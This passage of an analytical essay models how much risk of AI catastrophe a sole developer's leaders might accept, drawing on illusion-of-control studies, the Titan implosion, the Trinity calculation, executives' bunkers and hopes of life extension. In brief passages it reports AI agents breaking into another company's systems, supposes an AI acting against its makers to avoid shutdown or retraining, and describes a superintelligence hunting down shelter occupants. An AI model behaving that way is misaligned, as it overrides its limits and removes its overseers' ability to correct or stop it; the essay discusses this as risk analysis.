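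In another of Langer's experiments, greater involvement in a lottery made people more likely to turn down a better chance of winning. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned them all at once. When Langer offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept their tickets, compared with 32% of the others.

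Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) pointed out that a person might ask more for a chosen ticket because they like the player on it, or because they would regret selling it if it won. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, each participant received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. Participants bet 21 cents on average, whether they had picked their number or received it at random.

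In the last few experiments, which involved a prize hidden in one of several boxes, some people who chose a box did rate it more likely to win. But when Klusowski and colleagues also asked for ratings before the choice, they found that these people already favoured that box and chose it for that reason. Clark and Wohl accept this result but think Langer's broader idea still holds, since people who pick birthdays as lottery numbers also start by believing those numbers are special.

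If the same is true of AI, people who already believe they can control a dangerous technology are more likely to found a company that builds it. The leaders of frontier projects would then be unusually confident even if their jobs had no effect on their judgement.

Two related findings are closer to a developer's situation. Langer and Jane Roth found that people who won early in a game of pure chance came to think they were good at predicting it. FORRT lists two replications from 2022, one successful and one with mixed results, and the successful one found a smaller effect than expected. In the other study, which Clark and Wohl describe, patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on severe anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing.

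Langer's participants had no control, so any mistake about their control had to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, asked what happens when people do have some. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, summarises one of their experiments, in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen and then judged how much control they had. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and were accurate at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people judge their control imprecisely and can err in either direction, and that earlier research had studied only situations where people overestimate it.

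This study warrants caution because a Harvard investigation later found that Francesca Gino had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On the website Many Co-Authors, Don Moore reported that Gino had handled all the data for the 2011 paper, but that a new run of its second experiment largely reproduced the original result.

Together, these findings predict that a capable developer will underestimate its control over its systems when that control is strong and overestimate it when it is weak. As a made-up example, suppose a team's estimate of its control is correct at 50% and moves by only 0.6 points for each point of real change. If its real control falls from 85% to 15% as its systems grow more powerful, its estimate falls only from 71% to 29%. Once its real control drops below 50%, the team goes from being too cautious to being overconfident, and by then its experience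 consists mostly of worries that turned out to be exaggerated.

This kind of error would not necessarily make a leader reckless. With h at 40%, the leader goes ahead only if they estimate the team's control at above 77%. A team with these habits would give an estimate that high only if the true figure were above 95%, which would leave a risk of at most 2%. If the team would actually catch the problem 80% of the time, the risk would be 8%, which the leader should accept by their own standards. But the team would estimate its control at 68%, so the leader would see a risk of about 13% and stop. Misplaced confidence would have to be much stronger than this to overturn the base case.

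### The loss of the Titan

Stockton Rush was confident enough in his company's submersible to risk his own life in it. He ran OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, whereas deep-diving submersibles normally have hulls of steel or titanium. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush, who was piloting it, and the four people with him.

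Rush's company, OceanGate, had never checked that the finished hull was as strong as its design assumed, so it did not know how many dives the hull would survive. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the company tried to compensate with two sets of sensors. One measured strain in the hull for analysis after each dive. The other detected sounds of damage, and OceanGate relied on it to warn the pilot early enough to reach the surface. Nobody had shown that it could do this consistently, and it did not work as intended on the last dive.

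*OceanGate Titan*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces much of the report that US Coast Guard investigators published in August 2025. The warnings began more than five years before the accident. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, wrote a damning inspection report on the first hull and repeatedly asked for evidence that it was sound. At a two-hour meeting, Rush told Lochridge that there had to be some confidence in senior management, and that not everybody at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics. He also said that Lochridge's idea of the correct way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterwards. In March the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush that OceanGate's approach could have catastrophic results.

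During a dive in 2019, the hull made more than 150 loud cracking noises, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. OceanGate later found a four-foot crack and built a new hull. Nobody had been hurt, and Rush may have taken the episode as proof that a hull gives plenty of warning before it fails.

OceanGate gave the second hull only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the Titanic at 3,840 metres. When it advertised Titan's experience, it included the scrapped hull's 49 dives. In July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, people on board heard a loud bang. Rush said the submersible had shifted in its frame, the BBC reported, but sensor data later showed that layers of the hull had separated. When a contractor passed on passengers' worries about the bang, a director told her she had a bad attitude, and the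 company sent her home before her contract ended.

OceanGate therefore had data showing the damage almost a year before the accident. NTSB (2025), the report of the American transport safety agency, called the company's analysis of these data flawed. OceanGate also had a rule that three serious safety issues, or "strikes", would cancel a dive, but the Coast Guard found no dive that had been cancelled under this rule. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company had also never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert. Rush, who was effectively the chief executive, the safety officer and the main pilot, was free to stop at any time.

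The case for a sole developer assumes that someone who would bear the full consequences of a failure will be careful. Rush was in that position and was not careful. He also misled other people. The Coast Guard found that he had made sustained efforts to present Titan as indestructible, and it would have recommended a criminal referral if he had survived. But he would hardly have climbed into Titan if he had known that the hull was about to fail, so he probably believed at least that he would get enough warning.

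Confidence may not be the whole explanation, because OceanGate was also running out of money. By 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay temporarily. The end of the company might have made Rush's remaining years look much less attractive, which would lower S, the value of stopping. If a leader in the base case valued stopping at 35 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would rise from 9.1% to 20.5%, so even a fully informed leader would accept a 20% risk.

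### The Trinity calculation

Titan put five people at risk, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had to consider a risk to everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the air nearby and make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction had spread around the planet.

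A fire of this kind keeps going only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Very hot gas loses energy quickly, both by radiating it away and by expanding. Higher temperatures speed up both the gain and the loss, so the physicists had to work out whether the gain could ever exceed the loss. According to Science Musings (1992), a newspaper column, Robert Oppenheimer asked Hans Bethe and others to check the temperature at which nitrogen would ignite against the cooling they expected in the fireball. They concluded that a fire in the atmosphere was impossible.

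Teller later had Emil Konopinski go over the problem again at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that losses to radiation would exceed the gain from fusion at any temperature. They still recommended more work, partly because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion.

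Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, gave a different impression in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. He recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes Buck's article as saying that Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of that had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

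Other accounts give other numbers. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Compton approved the test with the chance of igniting the atmosphere put at slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times lower. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg says three in ten million. It is unclear how the physicists could have arrived at any such number, because comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a safety margin, not a probability. Bethe said it never occurred to him before the test that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.

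If Compton did use a limit of three in a million, he was about 30,000 times stricter than the leader in the base case. Someone with forty years to live who cared only about their own life would accept a three-in-a-million risk of death to gain about one more hour of life. The risk to Compton's own life therefore cannot explain his caution, and he must have given weight to everyone else's lives as well.

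Whatever the figure was, people inside the project decided it was acceptable. Compton and Oppenheimer, who were among the scientists in charge, relied on colleagues to check the work. The people whose lives were at stake did not know the project existed.

The project also had no real rival by the time of the Trinity test. In 1942 its scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them, but Germany never came close to building a bomb and surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. The war with Japan still gave the project a reason to hurry. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

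The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but similar calculations have gone wrong. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. A calculated risk of three in a million is mostly the risk if the calculation is sound. If experts make a serious mistake in even one such calculation in a thousand, the chance that the calculation is wrong is far larger than three in a million.

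### Two cases chosen for their endings

Titan is famous because it failed. Submersibles that return safely don't lead to inquiries, so a search for leaders who risked their own lives will turn up the careless ones. The Canadian investigators called Titan an outlier and found no other crewed deep-diving submersible with carbon fibre in its pressure hull. The explorer Victor Vescovo also piloted his own submersible, reaching the deepest point in the ocean in 2019, but he had an independent body certify it. Both men risked their own lives, so the danger alone cannot explain why Vescovo accepted outside checks and Rush resisted them.

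The Trinity test has the opposite bias. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody would be alive to study the decision. People can only look back on gambles with human extinction that they survived, so a good record in such cases is very weak evidence that the decisions were sound.

Two cases are too few to show how often leaders misjudge their control. The Titan disaster shows that risking their own lives doesn't always make leaders careful, which refutes the strongest form of the assumption about a sole developer. Most leaders in Rush's position might still have stopped.

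### What changes when the rivals are gone

AI leaders today often justify their work by comparing themselves with others. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast.

The argument holds if its premises are true. Suppose a careful company's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's carries 40%, and one of them will certainly be built. The careful company halves the risk by building its system first, even though 20% is far above its leader's break-even risk, and the same reasoning would justify building it at a 39% risk.

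A sole developer cannot use this argument, because it has no careless rival to beat. Its leaders could make a weaker version of the argument if they feared that a long pause would let a new rival catch up. They would then have to say who the rival was and how long it would take to catch up.

A developer can believe "we can stop in time" whether or not it has rivals. A sole developer could say it more convincingly than any company can now, because no competitor would punish it for stopping. Rush, too, was free to stop on every dive, but that freedom helps only people who notice the danger while they can still act.

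Companies' safety policies commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities and hold back if their safeguards are inadequate. But these policies have made exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A sole developer would always be in the lead, so this promise would bind it only if its leaders judged the risk to be significant.

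Leaders have mostly talked about whether they would be willing to stop. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this needed more technical work. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the company would stop developing a system that might escape its control. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. If he meant it, he would be more cautious without rivals.

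Amodei has been more doubtful that AI progress as a whole can be stopped, writing in an April 2025 essay that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In the same essay, he warned that developers do not understand the inner workings of their own systems. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027 by examining those inner workings.

Most of the leaders say openly that control is unsolved, an admission Rush never made about his hull, so their statements do not show an illusion of control. But they seem to assume they will recognise when to stop. The evidence for that is thin, given METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods. OpenAI paused in 2026 only after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and that was soon enough because the damage was limited.

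Merging the projects might also remove a source of warning. When one company's system misbehaves today, its competitors can learn from the accident before they build something similar, and they have good reason to take a rival's failure seriously. A sole developer would have only its own accidents to learn from, and its own leaders would decide whether an alarming incident was harmless.

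## Expecting to survive personally

A leader can judge the risk correctly, doubt that anyone can control the technology, and still go ahead because they expect to survive a catastrophe. This belief raises D, the value the leader places on catastrophe.

D is the chance of surviving multiplied by the years that would follow, with a miserable year counting as less than a whole one. Suppose the base-case leader thinks a shelter would give them an even chance of 20 further years. D rises from 0 to 10, and the break-even risk becomes

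B = (44 − 40) / (44 − 10) = 4/34 = 11.8%

compared with 9.1% before. The leader still refuses a 20% risk. To accept it, they would need a D above 24, which means better than a 60% chance of living out their forty years as comfortably as they do now. Few people would expect that from life underground. If a year among the ruins were worth half an ordinary one, a leader certain of surviving for all forty would have a D of 20 and a break-even risk of 16.7%, and would still stop.

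### Disasters that some people survive

No shelter would help in a total catastrophe, so a leader who expects to survive one is mistaken.

Disasters that kill most people are different, because a good shelter might work. Suppose an engineered disease would kill nine people in ten. A leader with a remote, self-sufficient estate is sure of surviving and expects the equivalent of 30 good years, so D is 30 and the break-even risk is 4/14, or 28.6%. Someone without an estate has one chance in ten of the same 30 years, so their D is 3 and their break-even risk is 9.8%. At a risk of 20%, the leader would go ahead and the other person would stop, although neither is wrong about any fact.

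A real project would probably carry both kinds of risk, so D would be an average over the two. If this leader would live 30 years after a survivable disaster and none after a total one, D exceeds 24 only when survivable disasters make up more than four-fifths of the risk.

Nobody knows how AI leaders divide the risk between disasters that would kill everyone and disasters that would leave survivors, but people in and around the industry do talk about the second kind. According to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), Bill Gates said in September 2026 that AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths. That would leave about seven in eight people alive. The article also describes a plan revealed in the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder put $500 million into Anthropic. Foundations linked to FTX had discussed buying the Pacific island of Nauru and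 building shelters there for use if between 50% and 99.99% of people died. They never carried out the plan.

AI companies also rehearse for smaller emergencies. *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news round-up, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have practised responding to AI-driven attacks on banks, power stations and water supplies. Some people in the industry thought a major incident could come within six to twelve months. A private well and a generator would be very useful if such an attack cut off water or power.

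Shelters would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence. They suit dangers that pass, such as fallout, epidemics and looting, because people underground only have to wait. A superintelligence that wanted them dead would not go away. It could find the shelter from building permits, suppliers' invoices or satellite images, and then take as long as it needed to get in. If it had taken over the planet's surface for some other use, it could also wait for the occupants' supplies to run out.

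### What AI leaders have prepared

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known remark about bunkers. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the journalist Karen Hao's account, which *The Atlantic* published in 2025. While outlining a plan to some new researchers, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he answered, adding that going into it would be optional. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker.

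According to Hao, Sutskever planned the bunker because he thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) gives the same reason, though many retellings treat the bunker as a plan to hide from AI. Such a bunker would make the scientists safer if their project succeeded, which raises G but does little for D. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and there is no sign that the company ever built it.

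Altman has been talking about his own preparations for ten years. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he prepared for survival as a hobby. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. In the interview he mostly talked about a lethal synthetic virus, and named an AI attack and nuclear war over scarce resources as the other popular scenarios among his friends. But The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* and Futurism's *Just in Case* both present his preparations as precautions against AI.

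In 2023 an interviewer asked Altman whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. Business Insider reported that he said he had "structures" but no bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". On a podcast in 2025 he described basements of heavily reinforced concrete, but again declined to call them a bunker. That conversation was about war, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*. In October 2026 he told *Vanity Fair* that his ranch could run without outside utilities. According to Antipov's summary of the interview, he accepted that he had a survivalist outlook, attributed it partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, and denied owning a bunker with guns on the walls.

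If Altman meant what he said in 2023, his D for a total catastrophe is 0, as the case for a sole developer assumes. His supplies would raise his D only for survivable disasters.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has the best-documented shelter, because *Wired* obtained the planning papers for his estate on Kauai, Hawaii. According to *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026), the papers show an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. Estimates for the whole estate start at $270 million. Zuckerberg has denied that the shelter is a doomsday bunker, and there is no record of him connecting it with AI.

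The evidence about other executives is weaker. The investor Peter Thiel bought land in New Zealand in 2015, but in 2022 the local authorities refused him permission to build a lodge into a hillside. Antipov found no evidence that Elon Musk designed Starbase, his company town in Texas, to outlast a global catastrophe. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some sort of refuge, but few of them can have been thinking about AI at the time.

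Some Anthropic employees may have considered a refuge specifically because of AI. Several outlets have retold a *Wall Street Journal* report, but their versions differ. The Korea Daily reported that employees were scouting for remote properties in September 2026, while Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), a Chinese article, said some early employees were considering buying land so that they could leave quickly if AI went wrong. According to Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), the discussions took place in the company's early days and nobody bought anything. The versions share only the claim that some employees took the idea of a refuge seriously.

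These preparations can also be a sign of caution. People rarely stock a shelter against something they consider impossible, so owning one suggests that a leader sees a higher risk, which pushes them towards stopping. Suppose a leader builds a shelter because they put the risk at 15%. If the shelter raises D to 10, their break-even risk is 11.8%, which is below their estimate, so they stop despite the protection the shelter gives.

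However, owning a shelter is weak evidence that a very rich person is worried, because it costs them so little. A $270 million estate is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as $270 is of $200,000, and people spend that much on dangers they hardly think about.

### Being spared, uploaded or frozen

A leader might also expect to survive without a shelter, believing that the AI would spare the people who made it. No head of a frontier company appears to have said this in public. The idea has circulated online since 2010, when Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it, which would leave those who helped safe. The suggestion became famous as "Roko's basilisk", though mostly as a curiosity. A researcher at Sutskever's 2023 meeting told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI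 would bring about "a rapture". In Christian tradition, the rapture takes the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. However, a colleague's description is poor evidence of what Sutskever expected for himself.

Leaders who hope that AI will be kind generally expect it to be kind to everyone. Musk said in 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. His argument is optimistic about the odds of catastrophe, but it doesn't give the AI's makers a better chance of surviving than anyone else. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that even an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive if it cared about them slightly, since sparing them would take so few resources. If Christiano is right, D is above 0 for everyone.

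An AI's makers may be in more danger than other people. They know how to shut the system down or retrain it, so an AI trying to protect itself would have a particular reason to act against them first.

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2018 that Altman was on the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for later technology to recover their memories. The procedure would kill the customer. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told the magazine. Joining the list took a refundable $10,000 deposit, so it did not require much conviction, and Altman did not present it as a way to survive an AI disaster.

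Uploading would be a poor way to survive an AI catastrophe. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and an uploaded mind would need electricity, spare parts and someone willing to maintain it. After a total catastrophe the AI would control all of these, so the upload would survive only if the system that had just killed everyone else kept it running. Uploading matters more as a hope of living far longer if AI succeeds.

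Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Thiel has signed up, but said in 2023 that he regarded it more as an ideological statement and didn't necessarily expect it to work. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher, has also arranged to be frozen. Neither man runs a frontier AI project. The bodies need regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen and are lost if these stop. In the 1970s nine bodies thawed in a vault in Chatsworth, California, after the money ran out.

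Belief in cryonics should therefore make a leader slightly more careful. Suppose they think that being frozen after an ordinary death has a 5% chance of giving them forty more years. That adds two years in expectation whether the project stops or succeeds, so S becomes 42 and G becomes 46. It adds nothing to D, because a total catastrophe would leave nobody to keep the bodies frozen. The break-even risk falls from 9.1% to 4/46, or 8.7%.

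### Whether protection makes people take more risk

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 by arguing that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians.

Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared American states as they introduced these laws. It found that seat belts saved lives, and it found no significant evidence that they encouraged careless driving. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, 18 of which did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

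Some studies do find compensation. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with anti-lock brakes and some without. The cars with anti-lock brakes had just as many accidents, and their drivers took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, had 80 people play a computer game in which they inflated a balloon for points and lost them if it burst. Some wore a helmet and others a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye-tracking camera. Those in helmets took more risks, although the helmet gave them no protection in the game. This is one small study, but if its result is sound, a shelter that would be useless against AI could still make its owner bolder.

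Bankers are a closer comparison, because they make decisions for an organisation. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws on married couples' property had limited how much a banker's household could lose if the bank failed, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more heavily, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. A banker's wedding date has little to do with their skill, so the protection probably caused these differences.

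All of this concerns money or ordinary accidents. Nobody has measured how protection affects people who decide about a catastrophe.

### Shelters for governments

Cold War governments faced a decision of that kind and built shelters for themselves. American commanders had a base inside Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania, and Congress had a bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia. Britain prepared an underground complex at Corsham, in Wiltshire, for about 4,000 people.

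American planners believed that such shelters could affect Soviet decisions. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership an explicit target for nuclear weapons, because planners reasoned that leaders who could not count on surviving a war would be less willing to start one. The directive shows what the planners feared, but not how Soviet leaders would have behaved.

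A shelter can also make a leader more patient. A president who could survive a first strike can wait for confirmation that a warning is real, whereas one who expects to die in it has only minutes to decide. Some warnings have been false, as in November 1979, when a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack.

The historical record doesn't settle the matter. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both had shelters in October 1962, and both backed away from war over the missiles in Cuba. But each stood to lose his country even if he survived. Garrett Graff's *Raven Rock* (2017) describes how Earl Warren, the chief justice, gave up his place in a government shelter because there was none for his wife. No one seems to have tested whether better-protected leaders took greater nuclear risks. Testing this would be hard because the main nuclear powers all built shelters and none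 has fought a nuclear war.

These shelters matter to proposals for a single AI project because the sole developer might be a state. Its political leaders would have publicly funded hardened bunkers, trained staff and guaranteed transport, designed for disasters that kill a great many people but not everyone. In such a disaster, they would have a higher D than most company executives could buy.

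## Hopes of a much longer life

Success might give a leader many times more years of life than a catastrophe would take from them. Radical life extension means medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing, so that people live for centuries or longer. Some people expect superintelligence to develop such medicine quickly, and a leader who agrees will place a much higher value on success (G). In the base case, a 20% risk of catastrophe is acceptable to the leader if success would add more than ten years to their life.

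### From forty years to 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how much risk the hope of a much longer life could justify. The result surprised many of his readers because he had argued for years that preventing human extinction should be a global priority.

His simplest model offers two choices: never build superintelligence, or launch it now and accept some chance that everyone dies at once. Without it, the average person has about forty years left. With it, rejuvenation would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. The break-even risk is then

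B = (1,400 − 40) / 1,400 = 97%

More modest hopes also give a high break-even risk. If success added only 20 years, G would be 60 and the break-even risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the risk would rise to 67%.

Most of the increase in B comes from the first few extra decades. B reaches 50% when G is 80 years, 80% when G is 200 and 90% when G is 400, so it makes little difference whether a leader hopes for 400 years or 1,400. The leader also doesn't need to be confident of living that long. A leader who sees a one-in-200 chance that success would give them 1,400 years, and otherwise expects the usual 44, has a G of 50.8 and goes ahead at a 20% risk.

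These figures give a year in the distant future the same weight as next year, but few people value them equally. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He cites research in which the value people place on a longer life grows more slowly than its length, roughly as the length to the power 0.74. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 93% for the 1,400-year life and from 33% to 26% for the 20-year gain.

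Impatience makes more difference. If a leader cares about 3% less for each year further away, 40 years of life expectancy count as about 18 years, and 1,400 count as about 33. The break-even risk is then 44%. At 5% a year it is 32%, about the risk a patient person would accept for 20 extra years. How much a leader cares about the next century is therefore a better guide to what they will do than how long they hope to live.

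Age also matters, because an older leader has fewer years to lose. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2022, a man of 40 can expect 38 more years, a man of 60 can expect 21, and a man of 75 can expect 11. If success offered each of them four extra years, their break-even risks would be 10%, 16% and 27%, so the oldest would accept a 20% risk even without hope of radical life extension.

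### Why money can't buy the same risk

Leaders of AI companies also stand to gain money and power, but for someone already rich, more money justifies very little risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024) explains why. In it, Chad Jones, the economist whose model Barnett cited, asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

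His answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life approaches a ceiling as a person gets richer, and no amount of money can take it past that ceiling. Set the value of being dead at 0, and let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year of life is then worth

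7 − 1/c

Jones sets the value of a year of life at 6 for an average American, to match American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what the average person consumes. Doubling that person's consumption raises the value to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. For someone who already spends a hundred times the average, a year is worth 6.99, so spending more would add almost nothing.

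A longer life has no such ceiling, because it adds whole years worth 6 or 7 each. To compare the two, Jones adds up the value of all future years, giving later ones less weight. With his figures, an average American's total is

V = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly chance of dying and g is the growth rate. Without AI, m is 1%, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and g is 2%, so V is 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, V rises to 342, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, so that people live for 200 years on average, V rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29.0%.

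Nearly all of that increase comes from the longer life. Halving the chance of dying would justify a 26% risk even if growth stayed at 2%. By the same formula, a person who consumes a hundred times the average should accept a risk of about 0.05% for the faster growth alone, and 25% if they would also live longer. A billionaire who thinks this way might well risk extinction for a longer life, though not for more money.

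The result for wealth is sensitive to the assumed risk aversion. At 1.01, the ceiling is about 106 instead of 7, so extra wealth keeps its appeal for much longer, and Jones finds that people would accept a 35% risk for 10% growth even if nobody lived any longer. At 3, they would accept a 1.9% risk for the growth alone and 26.5% if it came with the longer life. The case for gambling on a longer life is strong at all three values, but the case for gambling on wealth alone is strong only if people tire of extra wealth very slowly.

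### A hope that everyone shares

Jones's planner acts for the whole population, but the size of the population doesn't affect the decision. In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each further year makes all N people richer but adds a small chance of killing them all. N multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out, and the planner chooses what one typical person would choose for themselves.

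A leader's hope of a longer life therefore need not conflict with the public's interests, as long as AI would give everyone the same extra centuries. This applies Barnett's argument about widely shared benefits to longer life.

The leader and the public will accept different levels of risk if they differ in some way that matters to the gamble. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR) that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. They may also expect to be first in line for treatment. Suppose a leader is sure of getting 1,400 years, while an ordinary person has one chance in a thousand of the same treatment and otherwise gets the base-case 44 years. The leader's break-even risk is 97% and the ordinary person's is 12%. The gap is this large only when access is very scarce.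 With one chance in ten, the ordinary person's break-even risk rises to 78%.

In Jones's model, caring more about future generations can make a leader more or less cautious about AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If it doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the leader values. If the AI also halves the chance of dying, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

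The reason is that future people would live longer too. If the same number of people are born every year, doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who simply adds up years of life would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. This assumes that humanity would never extend life without the AI. If ordinary medicine would do so within a few centuries, a patient planner would lose little by refusing the gamble. Jones also points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk.

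### When to launch

So far the leader has had to launch now or never. A sole developer could also launch later, when the system might be safer. For a leader who hopes for centuries, nearly everything of value comes after a successful launch. To enjoy it, they must live until the launch and the launch must succeed. If m is their yearly chance of dying and p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at a launch t years from now, the chance of both is

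e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Delaying the launch by a year adds a chance m that a person dies before it. They lose a longer life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. The expected loss is therefore m(1 − p), and waiting is worthwhile as long as p falls by more than that each year.

The table applies this rule to three American men, using the Social Security Administration's death rates and a risk that starts at 20%. In the last two columns, each man reconsiders every year as he ages. Safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year in one column and half in the other.

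| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Waits if the risk falls this year by more than | Launch if a tenth of the risk goes each year | Launch if half the risk goes each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.34% | 0.27 points | after 12 years, at 5.6% | after 5 years, at 0.6% |
| 60 | 1.25% | 1.0 point | after 4 years, at 13% | after 3 years, at 2.5% |
| 75 | 3.71% | 3.0 points | at once, at 20% | after 2 years, at 5% |

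Women die at lower rates (0.18%, 0.77% and 2.60% at these ages), so they would wait at least as long. Rich people with excellent doctors probably would too.

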